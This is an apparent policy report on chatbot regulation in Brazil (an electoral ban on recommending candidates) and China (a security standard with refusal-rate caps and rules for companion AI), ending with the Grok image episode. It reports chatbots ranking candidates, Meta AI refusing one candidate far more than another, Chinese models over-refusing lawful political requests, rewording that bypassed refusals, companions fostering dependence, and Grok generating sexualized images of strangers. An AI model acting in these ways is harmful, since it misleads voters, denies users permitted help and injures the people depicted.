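Brazil has a binding rule on what chatbots may say about elections, unlike India, whose 2024 advisory on chatbots wasn't binding. Since March 2026, companies that offer chatbots in Brazil may not let them recommend a candidate, even to a user who asks. Brazil's electoral court issued the rule, and Congress has yet to pass a general AI law.

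### Where Bill 2338/2023 stands

The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since the Senate passed it in December 2024. In June 2026, after the missed vote in May, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a new vote conditional on an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A deal in advance saves time because the Senate has to vote again if the Chamber changes the text. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On October 1, the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

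Only a few clauses of the Senate's version of the bill would apply directly to outputs. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation. Synthetic media would need an embedded identifier, much as in India. The bill would also ban systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material. The Chamber of Deputies may still change these clauses.

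### The electoral court's rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organizes elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges the disputes that follow. On March 2, 2026, its seven members unanimously approved new rules for the October elections. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) amends a 2019 resolution on election advertising.

The standing resolution already banned deepfakes in campaigns. One case involved a deepfake of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo endorsing a candidate named Leitão. TSE (2026) held that the falsification was enough for a breach, with no need to prove that it could mislead voters. India's definition covers only media that people are likely to mistake for real, so it might not have covered a fake this implausible.

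**Labels.** Whoever is responsible for an election ad with synthetic images, audio or video must state prominently that the content is fabricated or altered and which technology they used.

Brazil's election rules bar anyone from publishing or boosting new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled, from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after. Voting in the first round ended on the afternoon of Sunday, October 4, so the ban ran from Thursday afternoon to Monday afternoon. A fake that appears on the eve of an election leaves no time for a denial, and with a total ban, moderators don't have to decide which fakes are harmful.

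Platforms share liability if they don't immediately remove synthetic media that breaks these rules. Once they know a court has ordered a post's removal, they must also remove copies that are "substantially equivalent". India's rule covers only identical copies, but it has still led to disputes about greeting cards. If a complainant would find it too hard to prove a clip is fake, the judge can make the other side prove the clip is lawful.

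**Chatbots.** Article 28, paragraph 1-C binds "application providers" that offer AI systems, which clearly includes OpenAI with ChatGPT and probably includes a news site that runs a chatbot on another company's model. Their systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even if the user asks. They also may not express opinions, indicate a preference or favor anyone "directly or indirectly". The same paragraph bans sexual images of candidates and election ads that amount to political violence against women. It does not define "rank" or "prioritize", and it sets no penalty of its own.

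### "Who should I vote for?"

A voter in Belo Horizonte might ask a chatbot this question a week before the election. The resolution's text settles whether some answers are allowed but leaves others unclear.

| Answer | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Vote for candidate A" | Breach |
| "If crime is your main concern, A has the best record" | Breach, since this is still a recommendation |
| Five questions about the voter's views, then "You're closest to A" | Probably a breach, since the voter's request is no excuse |
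| "I can't tell you how to vote, but here are the main names", in the order of the polls | Unclear |
| Every registered candidate in random order, with links to their programs | Probably allowed |
| A refusal and a link to the TSE's website | Allowed, if the chatbot treats all candidates alike |

The ban on matching quizzes has a drawback, because an undecided voter would probably learn more from a quiz than from a list of links. A website without AI could also offer the same quiz.

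The unclear case matters most because chatbots answer this way so often. Any list must put someone first, and a list of "main names" leaves the others out. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. When chatbots mentioned both President Lula and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, they put Lula first in 98.7% of answers. The article stresses that this isn't a sign of political preference, and Lula's position as president may explain it. But alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, by first name or surname, and a developer could easily shuffle the names.

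Polls raise a similar problem. A literal reading would stop a chatbot from answering "Who is ahead?", which would be absurd when newspapers print the figures. A more sensible reading would let it report a poll when a voter asks for one, but not name the front-runner when asked who is best. Perplexity gave such an answer in May. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it replied that Tarcísio de Freitas was the strongest name and cited an 82.5% chance on a prediction market. Brazil had banned election contracts on such markets the month before.

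### How the chatbots answered

An AFP report in The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), says chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate six months before the vote. The most systematic evidence comes from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which put voters' questions to seven chatbots in repeated rounds. It opened a new free account for each chatbot and asked every question in a fresh conversation. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) compares a round from March, before the rule took effect, with one from May. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports the July results.

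| Answers that ranked candidates | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The safer conclusion is that the ban made no visible difference to how often chatbots ranked candidates, although the average rose between March and May. Meta AI accounts for that whole increase. It had blocked election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The samples also appear small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 graded answers per tool, so a single answer moves a tool's score by nine points. The July round added governors' races in all 27 states, and chatbots ranked candidates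 more often in those (93%) than in the presidential race (81%).

The percentages also depend on a broad definition of ranking. Because there was no settled case law, ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates, whatever the criterion. By July this included answers that named only a few candidates without giving a reason for the choice. The definition affected Claude's score considerably, because whenever a user asked for the best candidate, Claude declined to give an opinion and then provided an overview that put the candidates in order.

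The TSE's own anti-disinformation unit was much more lenient. On September 2, it told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026). Most of the answers ITS Rio quotes would pass if only open endorsements counted as recommendations, but some would fail under any definition. In May, for example, Grok gave a "practical recommendation" on crime that rated the candidate Ronaldo Caiado as having the best proven record of reducing violence. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that a study by the campaign group Eko also found chatbots that suggested candidates.

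Another weakness concerned Brazil's electronic voting machines. InternetLab, a think tank in São Paulo, found that generative AI tools reinforced distrust of the electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). Platforms must remove false claims about the machines without waiting for a court order. But that duty is written for content that users publish, and it is uncertain whether it covers a chatbot's own replies.

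Nascimento (2026) argued in August, in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, that Brazil had a ban but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. The resolution requires providers to write compliance plans with measurable indicators, but an order of July 28 lets companies keep data about their AI confidential, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026). The court could have avoided much of the disagreement by publishing 50 questions and a rule for grading the answers.

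### Meta AI and the unequal refusals

Electoral prosecutors opened an inquiry into whether generative AI companies were breaking the rules, and asked the TSE what it had learned in its meetings with the companies, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. The firmest action came in a lawsuit in which Lula's coalition accused Meta of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts. The TSE issued 17 orders to Meta that applied until the end of the runoff. One required Meta AI to treat both presidential candidates by the same criterion.

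Meta's own data showed that, before the company corrected the problem, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other, according to the lead judge's opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*. An average of the two rates, about 61%, would have hidden the difference.

On November 10, the court fined Meta R$7.5 million. Emerenciano (2026), in *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais*, reports that the decision was unanimous. The fine was R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six days. It covers Meta's handling of all the orders, including late replies, partial compliance, and information supplied in a foreign language or only in aggregate. The court did not find that Meta had meant to help either candidate.

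The legal basis was a platform's general duty of care toward the election, not the ban on recommendations. Even so, the case is a warning to developers who see refusal as the safe choice, because a filter that blocks one candidate's name more often than another's can favor a candidate without producing an opinion. Testers can easily find this by sending the same questions with the names swapped.

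### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms

The Supreme Court, a separate body from the TSE, changed the rules on user content in June 2025. Under Article 19 of Brazil's internet law of 2014, a platform was liable for what its users posted only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. By eight votes to three, the court held that this protected people's rights too little and was partly unconstitutional. Until Congress passes a new law, liability depends on the type of content:

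- For most illegal content, a platform becomes liable if it ignores a notice, which need not come from a court.
- For defamation and other offenses against a person's honor, it is still liable only after a court order.
- For paid ads and networks of bots, the court presumes liability without any notice, unless the platform acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For a list of very serious content, including terrorism, incitement to suicide and child sexual abuse, a platform is liable if its precautions fail systematically.

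Email and private messages keep the old rule, and the TSE's election rules continue to apply alongside the ruling.

The ruling concerns third-party content, so it applies to AI output once a user posts it. For example, a platform that takes money to show a deepfake of a doctor selling fake pills is presumed liable. The ruling doesn't fit a chatbot's own answer, because no third party wrote it. In the ruling, "chatbot" refers to automated accounts that spread posts.

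Take Maria Fernandes, the physiotherapist in São Paulo whom a chatbot falsely accused of insurance fraud. If a user posts a screenshot of the accusation on Facebook, Meta can wait for a court order before removing it, because the claim is defamatory. If Maria sues the chatbot's company, it would struggle to invoke Article 19 and would have to defend the accusation as its own product under ordinary civil and consumer law.

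### The demand to Meta over sexualized chatbots

Users had built chatbot characters with Meta's AI Studio that looked and talked like children and took part in sexual conversations. On August 18, 2025, two months after the ruling, the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in legal matters, demanded that Meta immediately remove them from Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. It also gave Meta 72 hours to explain how the company kept sexual content away from minors, since the services were open to anyone aged 13 or over.

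The letter was an out-of-court notice, so it carried no fine, but it created a record that Meta knew about the chatbots. Under the new ruling, which the letter cited, a platform can be liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it online.

Nobody has settled whether such a chatbot counts as user content. The user chooses the name, the picture and the instructions, but Meta's model writes every sentence. If the chatbot is the user's content, Meta has to act once it receives a notice or if its precautions fail systematically. If the sentences are Meta's, it is responsible for them from the first conversation. Treating the sentences as Meta's seems better, since Meta can train or filter the model and the user can't. It still makes sense to treat the profile picture as the user's content.

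### ECA Digital

Congress soon gave regulators a firmer legal basis with Law 15.211, known as ECA Digital, which extends Brazil's 1990 child-protection statute to digital services. President Lula signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It covers any digital product aimed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use. A general-purpose chatbot that helps with homework is almost certainly covered.

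Providers must take reasonable measures, from the design stage onward, to prevent minors from encountering harms including sexual exploitation, pornography, bullying, and encouragement of self-harm, drug use, self-diagnosis or self-medication. Services unsuitable for minors need reliable age checks, and a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Providers must also make default settings protective and give parents supervision tools. The law mentions AI directly in one clause, which requires providers to review AI tools regularly for their suitability for children and make it possible to switch off non-essential functions.

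Suppose a 14-year-old in Recife uses a chatbot for a history essay, then starts a romantic role-play, and later asks whether feeling tired and sad means depression and which pills would help. The chatbot can help with the essay. The provider has to keep the role-play from becoming sexual, which it could do through training, a filter or a separate mode for teenagers. The chatbot can describe depression, but it shouldn't diagnose the user or suggest a dose, and it should encourage the user to talk to an adult or a doctor.

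A tester could run this conversation from a teenager's account in ten minutes. As under India's rules on synthetic media, one bad reply wouldn't prove a breach, but the same bad reply in 20 of 50 attempts would be hard to defend. The data-protection agency, the ANPD, enforces the law. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation, and a court can suspend the service.

### Judges as rule makers

Defenders of the TSE argue that Congress delegated technological rules to it. TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) reports a justice's argument that this delegation lets the court respond faster than the legislature. The delay of the AI bill supports that argument. The court also consulted the public, holding a hearing in February and receiving 326 contributions on the advertising rules. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) found that the final text improved on the draft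 by adopting suggestions from the public, but still had unclear passages and gaps.

Critics object that the same judges write the rules, enforce them and hear the cases. Desideri (2026) warns in *Regras do TSE para IA e redes estão sendo aplicadas contra jornalistas* that courts have used the rules on AI and social media against journalists and news outlets, who were not the intended targets. The US government has criticized a related TSE rule on platforms' algorithms.

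The legal basis is also weaker than the resolution suggests. The resolution relies on Article 105 of the elections law, under which the TSE issues instructions by March 5 of an election year. Where the lead judge's opinion quotes the article, an ellipsis replaces the words that limit the court to regulation and forbid it to restrict rights or create penalties that aren't in the law.

This objection is weak against the labeling rule, which specifies how campaigns must advertise honestly. It is stronger against the ban on recommendations. A private answer to one voter's question isn't obviously advertising, and the resolution itself exempts private messages between people. The rules therefore let a friend recommend a candidate on WhatsApp but forbid a chatbot from recommending one. There is a good reason to treat them differently, since one company's model can influence millions of voters in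 the same way. But that is a new policy about what citizens may ask a machine, and an elected legislature should decide it.

The Supreme Court faced the same objection in 2025. The three dissenters voted to leave Article 19 as Congress had written it. One of them, Kassio Nunes Marques, was the lead judge on the TSE's chatbot ban the following March.

ECA Digital weakens the claim that judges have to act because Congress can't. Congress passed the law, based on a 2022 bill, within weeks of a public outcry over the sexualization of children online. Legislators find it easier to agree on protecting children than on rules for their own elections, because every party has something to lose from election rules. They still have time to act before the 2028 municipal elections. The chatbot ban is now part of a standing resolution, so it will apply again in those elections unless the court or Congress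 changes it.

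## China: a security standard with refusal rates, and rules for emotionally interactive AI

Chinese companies have a published test for what their models write, and its pass marks include a limit on how often a model may refuse to answer. By contrast, Brazil's electoral court published no test for its ban on chatbots recommending candidates.

The test grew out of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Besides banning certain content, Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. According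 to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final text dropped the draft's fines, which leaves an order to suspend the service as the main sanction, though fines under other laws remain possible.

Checking a chatbot for socialist values requires deciding what to ask it. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, explain that the measures had no benchmarks or testing procedures, and that the CAC's technical standards group, TC260, supplied them some months later. TC260's February 2024 document, TC260-003, is translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public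 Security were among the organizations that drafted the national standard.

### Three tests and their pass marks

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values and range from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

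The company writes its own test questions, updates them at least once a month and tests a random sample.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% |

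The numbers are the same in both documents, but their status differs. In TC260-003, all three pass marks are requirements and the sizes of the banks are recommendations. The national standard has only the 90% mark in its main text and puts the two refusal rates and the question banks in an appendix labeled "for reference". The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

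The "T" in GB/T marks the whole standard as recommended, so it formally belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder at the start of this report. But TC260 wrote it to support filing, and companies that must file have little reason to ignore it. In an introduction to the translation, however, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are very enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

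The 90% test applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as what the model writes before any further processing. On a literal reading, a company has to train the behavior into the model itself, because filtering the output afterward would not help it pass.

The national standard also left out some clauses of the older TC260-003. Under that document, a company building on someone else's foundation model had to choose one filed with the authorities, which ruled out most foreign models. Services had to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies now set that number themselves. TC260-003 also included an instruction for providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, but no test for them.

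### A model that passes two tests and fails the third

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou tests two versions of a model before filing.

| | Needed | Cautious version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 960 | 925 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions, out of 300 | At least 285 | 294 | 279 |
| Refusals of ordinary questions, out of 300 | At most 15 | 27 | 9 |

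The cautious version passes the first two tests easily but fails the third because it refuses 9% of the ordinary questions. The looser version refuses only 3% of those, but it answers 21 of the forbidden questions, six more than allowed. Under the national standard's appendix, failing any one of these tests makes the model's output non-compliant. Under TC260-003, the developer could instead report that it met the requirements in part and describe how it planned to fix the rest.

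Without the cap on refusals, a developer could pass with a useless model that declined every question. It would score 100% on both of the first two tests, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The cap is the only numerical requirement that protects users who ask ordinary questions. Such caps are rare. Neither India's guidance for banks nor Brazil's election rules limit how often a chatbot may refuse, and Meta AI's unequal refusals in Brazil show what can happen when a developer assumes that refusing does no harm.

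The sample is small for such fine distinctions. A model with a true refusal rate of 7% on ordinary questions would still pass about one time in ten by chance. Since TC260-003 lets companies assess themselves, a developer could quietly draw ten fresh samples and have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once.

### What the political categories demand

Several of the political risks are very broad. An accurate answer about air pollution might harm "the national image", and one about a strike might undermine "social stability". The list ends with any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

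A developer can't deal with this by having the model avoid politics. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions on each. So the model has to explain how the National People's Congress works, and the explanation must be free of all 31 risks. The accuracy clause also constrains these answers, because it calls for content that fits "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That's harmless for chemistry, but mainstream perception of the Communist Party's history is partly a product of censorship.

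The standard also lets the developer decide which bank a question belongs in. "Why did people protest in Beijing in 1989?" is a question about Chinese history, but a cautious company would surely put it in the bank of questions to refuse.

The pass marks alone don't guarantee political obedience. If a bank of 2,000 questions included only the minimum of 50 on subversion, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5%. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all 12 instead of refusing could still score 96%. No Chinese company would rely on this, because the CAC also runs its own audits. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment account that says these audits concentrate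 on politically sensitive questions.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. For most models, the researchers ran 100 conversations, each with all 145 questions in random order.

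| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| The five American models | 0–3% |

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. The 22% includes ordinary hallucinations, so not all of it is censorship.

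The study's best evidence that regulation causes this gap comes from 30 less sensitive questions, on which the Chinese and American models differed much less. If the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general, the gap should have stayed. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect, also refused least. But that's a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim a causal link. Training data probably plays some part. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that even commercial models answer more favorably about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

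Chinese models also differ widely from one another. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, ran its 10,030 prompts on Alibaba's QwQ-32B for comparison. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen crackdown. Counting clear refusals would miss slanted answers, but the difference is still striking for two models from the same country. Some of it may depend on whether a company intervenes in the model itself or in the service around it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own service, and one kind of censorship it found was an error message, "Content Exists Risk", instead of an answer. The message seems to come from a filter, so someone running the model elsewhere might never see it.

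The most informative experiment is a newer one by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so the same petition could be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Half of the requests involved organizing people and half only expressed an opinion. In each half, some requests supported the government and some opposed it.

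| Share refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same request used Chinese city names, it declined and pointed to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same. The American models' 23% is a reason to be careful about attributing the difference to regulation, though, because those models aren't bound by the CAC's rules. They may hold back because organizing a petition in China can be dangerous for the person who asks.

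The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests that only criticized it (42%). This fits older research on Chinese social media, where censors left up a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, however. Three of the four could recognize critical requests as non-mobilizing, and labeled them that way 95% of the time when asked, but often refused them anyway.

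Refusing 42% of lawful criticism seems hard to reconcile with a rule that a model must answer everything that isn't obviously extreme. The 5% cap on refusals doesn't prevent this because the question bank covers topics such as history and geography, and developers don't have to include requests for help with a complaint letter. A developer also risks more when the model answers too much, which brings trouble with the regulator, than when it answers too little, which does little more than annoy users.

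Another weakness of the cap is that the standard doesn't define a refusal, so a developer could plausibly count a deflection as an answer and meet the cap without helping the user. Deflections, which sent the user to official channels or offered heavily qualified help without openly refusing, made up 23% of the Chinese models' responses on political topics in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and foreign countries was much smaller in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points compared with 62 in English.

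Liu and colleagues also tested whether automated rewording could get around refusals, using a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging elections. It worked on about three quarters of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. These results and the Chinese-language ones are preliminary. The study can't show that regulation caused any of the pattern, because it covered only how the models behaved.

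### Rules for emotionally interactive AI

The 2023 measures and the standard cover what a model writes. Measures that the CAC and four other departments issued on April 10, 2026, and that took effect on July 15, also cover how months of conversation affect the user. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated all 32 articles into Japanese.

The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public in mainland China continuous emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and similar services are not covered as long as they don't involve such interaction. A girlfriend app is clearly covered. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because the same user may ask it for a spreadsheet formula and also talk to it every night about a divorce.

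Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test for emotional interaction while the rules were still a draft. An exchange would count if it met at least two of three conditions: the system recognizes the user's emotions, it changes what it writes as a result, and it answers in a structured empathetic style. A chatbot that notices anger and apologizes might already meet all three, so the test could apply broadly. TC260 has called for submissions for a standard to accompany the measures, according to Singer and Sheehan.

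The final text differs from the draft of December 2025 in several ways that matter to companies and users.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction by a service that imitates a human personality | Only continuous emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| User clearly at risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with help and alerts the contact, but no human has to take over |
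| Minors | A guardian must agree to companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives at all; parental consent for other emotional services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and prominent warnings only |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all of it | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |

Most of the changes favor companies. Nearly all the companies train on users' conversations, and Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the consent rule would soften. The human takeover was a doubtful idea anyway because, as the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had pointed out, a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text also allows some uses by older people that the draft would have banned. For example, a widow can talk to an imitation of her late husband.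 That will comfort some people, but it also leaves an opening for fraud.

Only the rules for minors became stricter. A 16-year-old may use a companion that acts as a friend but not one that plays a boyfriend or a mother. Providers must use effective means to identify minors, switch them to a special mode, and let adults appeal if they are mistaken for minors. In that mode, parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

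### One reply, one evening, six weeks

Suppose Wen, who is 24, uses a companion app. Some of the provider's duties concern a single reply. The app may not encourage self-harm, verbally abuse Wen or coax out private information. If Wen types "I want to stop now", the service must stop promptly, and a reply like "Stay a little longer, I'll be lonely" would probably be a breach. A tester can check each of these duties by sending a few messages, much like the test questions in the security standard.

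After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind Wen of the time in the chat or a pop-up. The rule is easy to test but also easy to avoid, because Wen could use the service for three separate 110-minute sessions in a day, five and a half hours in total, without getting a reminder.

Compliance with other duties can be judged only over weeks of conversation. Article 8 bans flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 prohibits services from making it a goal to replace users' social contact. If the companion writes "Your friends don't understand you the way I do" once, that's a bad reply, but writing something similar every few days for six weeks while Wen stops answering friends' calls is the harm that Article 8 describes. No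 single message proves that harm, though, and Wen may have drifted away from those friends for other reasons.

A test for dependence would have to be quite different from a bank of 2,000 questions. Testers could simulate users over weeks of conversation and compare how often, at the beginning and at the end, the companion encourages them to see other people. They could also examine the provider's records of how use grows, which the security assessment already covers in part. Both approaches require a limit on how much dependence is acceptable, which the measures don't set.

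When the provider notices signs of dependence, it must prominently remind the user that the content comes from AI. This seems a weak remedy, because Wen already knows that the companion is a machine, as do most people who become attached to one.

### Users in crisis

If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is facing or has suffered a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must provide these contact details when they register.

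The second step could save lives, but mistakes would be common. Suppose a service has a million users and 1,000 of them are in real danger in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. After each false alarm, a parent or spouse might learn that the user had been confiding in a chatbot, and perhaps what the conversations were about. The requirement that the danger be clear should reduce false alarms, but it would also miss people who only hint at danger. A provider could also have a trained employee read the flagged conversation before calling anyone, which the measures allow but no longer require.

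### Consumer protection and content control

One argument for the rules is that companion apps earn more when people use them longer, and lonely people are badly placed to judge whether an app is doing them good. China has long limited children's time on video games, and Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) contrasts the draft with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American laws treat the chatbot as a neutral tool, let users choose their relationships with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach accepts that users are vulnerable and tries to protect them more broadly.

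The Chinese and Californian rules overlap a good deal. California also requires disclosure, referrals to suicide prevention services and a reminder to take a break, though the reminder comes after three hours instead of two. The rules differ more in enforcement, since a Californian can sue the company for damages, whereas the Chinese measures rely on the CAC and other authorities.

The case against the measures starts with the first ban in Article 8, which controls political content rather than protecting lonely users. A companion may not generate content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past), spreads rumors or goes against socialist core values. Training data must fit those values too. People tell a companion things they would never post online, and the provider has to monitor their emotional state, keep logs and know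 whom to contact in an emergency. A government could use these records to find out who is angry about a layoff or a demolished house. The measures require providers to respect privacy throughout, but also to cooperate with inspections by several authorities, including the police.

The political bans add little, because the 2023 measures already applied to public chatbots. Most of the new rules protect consumers, and the easy exit, the limits for children and the ban on encouraging self-harm would be good rules anywhere. The main drawback is the monitoring, because a provider can't detect dependence without following a user's moods over time, and in China the user has little protection if the state wants the resulting data. Article 16 lets users delete their chat history, but this helps only if the provider keeps no other copy.

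Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, raise a more technical objection. They support the measures but find the definitions imprecise, the regulated parties unclear and the categories of vulnerable people too crude. They would add users' mental state to those categories and separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. Both points are sound. Under the current rules, a healthy 17-year-old gets a special mode by default, but a 30-year-old with severe depression gets one only if the app's makers decide to add one. And a company that rents out a model can't tell from the text what duties it has to users of a companion app that another company built on it.

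### Enforcement so far

The CAC has enforced the rules on generative AI through filing, audits and campaigns. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to the CAC's report, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and companies including 360 improved the systems that block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC describes these changes as corrections by the companies, which is consistent with it rarely needing to use its power to close a service.

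The companion measures had their largest visible effect on July 15, the day they came into force. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China's two largest AI platforms shut down their services for customized AI personas that day, after ten days' notice. Millions of users had built relationships with these characters. For a large platform, closing the service was probably cheaper than complying, since user-made personas are hard to supervise and bring in little revenue compared with the rest of the business.

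This was harsh on the people the measures are meant to protect. Someone who had become dependent on a persona lost it in ten days, with no gradual withdrawal. Article 20 requires providers to tell users in advance that a service will end, but it sets no minimum notice period and no duty to support users distressed by the loss. The CAC could add both without weakening the rest of the measures.

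## The Grok image episode of January 2026: several governments act on one model

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X, after users discovered that it would undress people in photos. India and Brazil objected to the resulting images but left Grok running and told X to fix the problem. By contrast, Chinese platforms shut down their AI personas themselves in July 2026.

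### Three million images in eleven days

X opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could find a stranger's holiday photo on X and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly. Grok didn't check whether she had agreed or how old she was.

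*X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted more than 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors. That is roughly 190 sexualized images a minute. Earlier press reports had estimated one a minute over a single day, or 1,440 images. The two counts probably covered different things.

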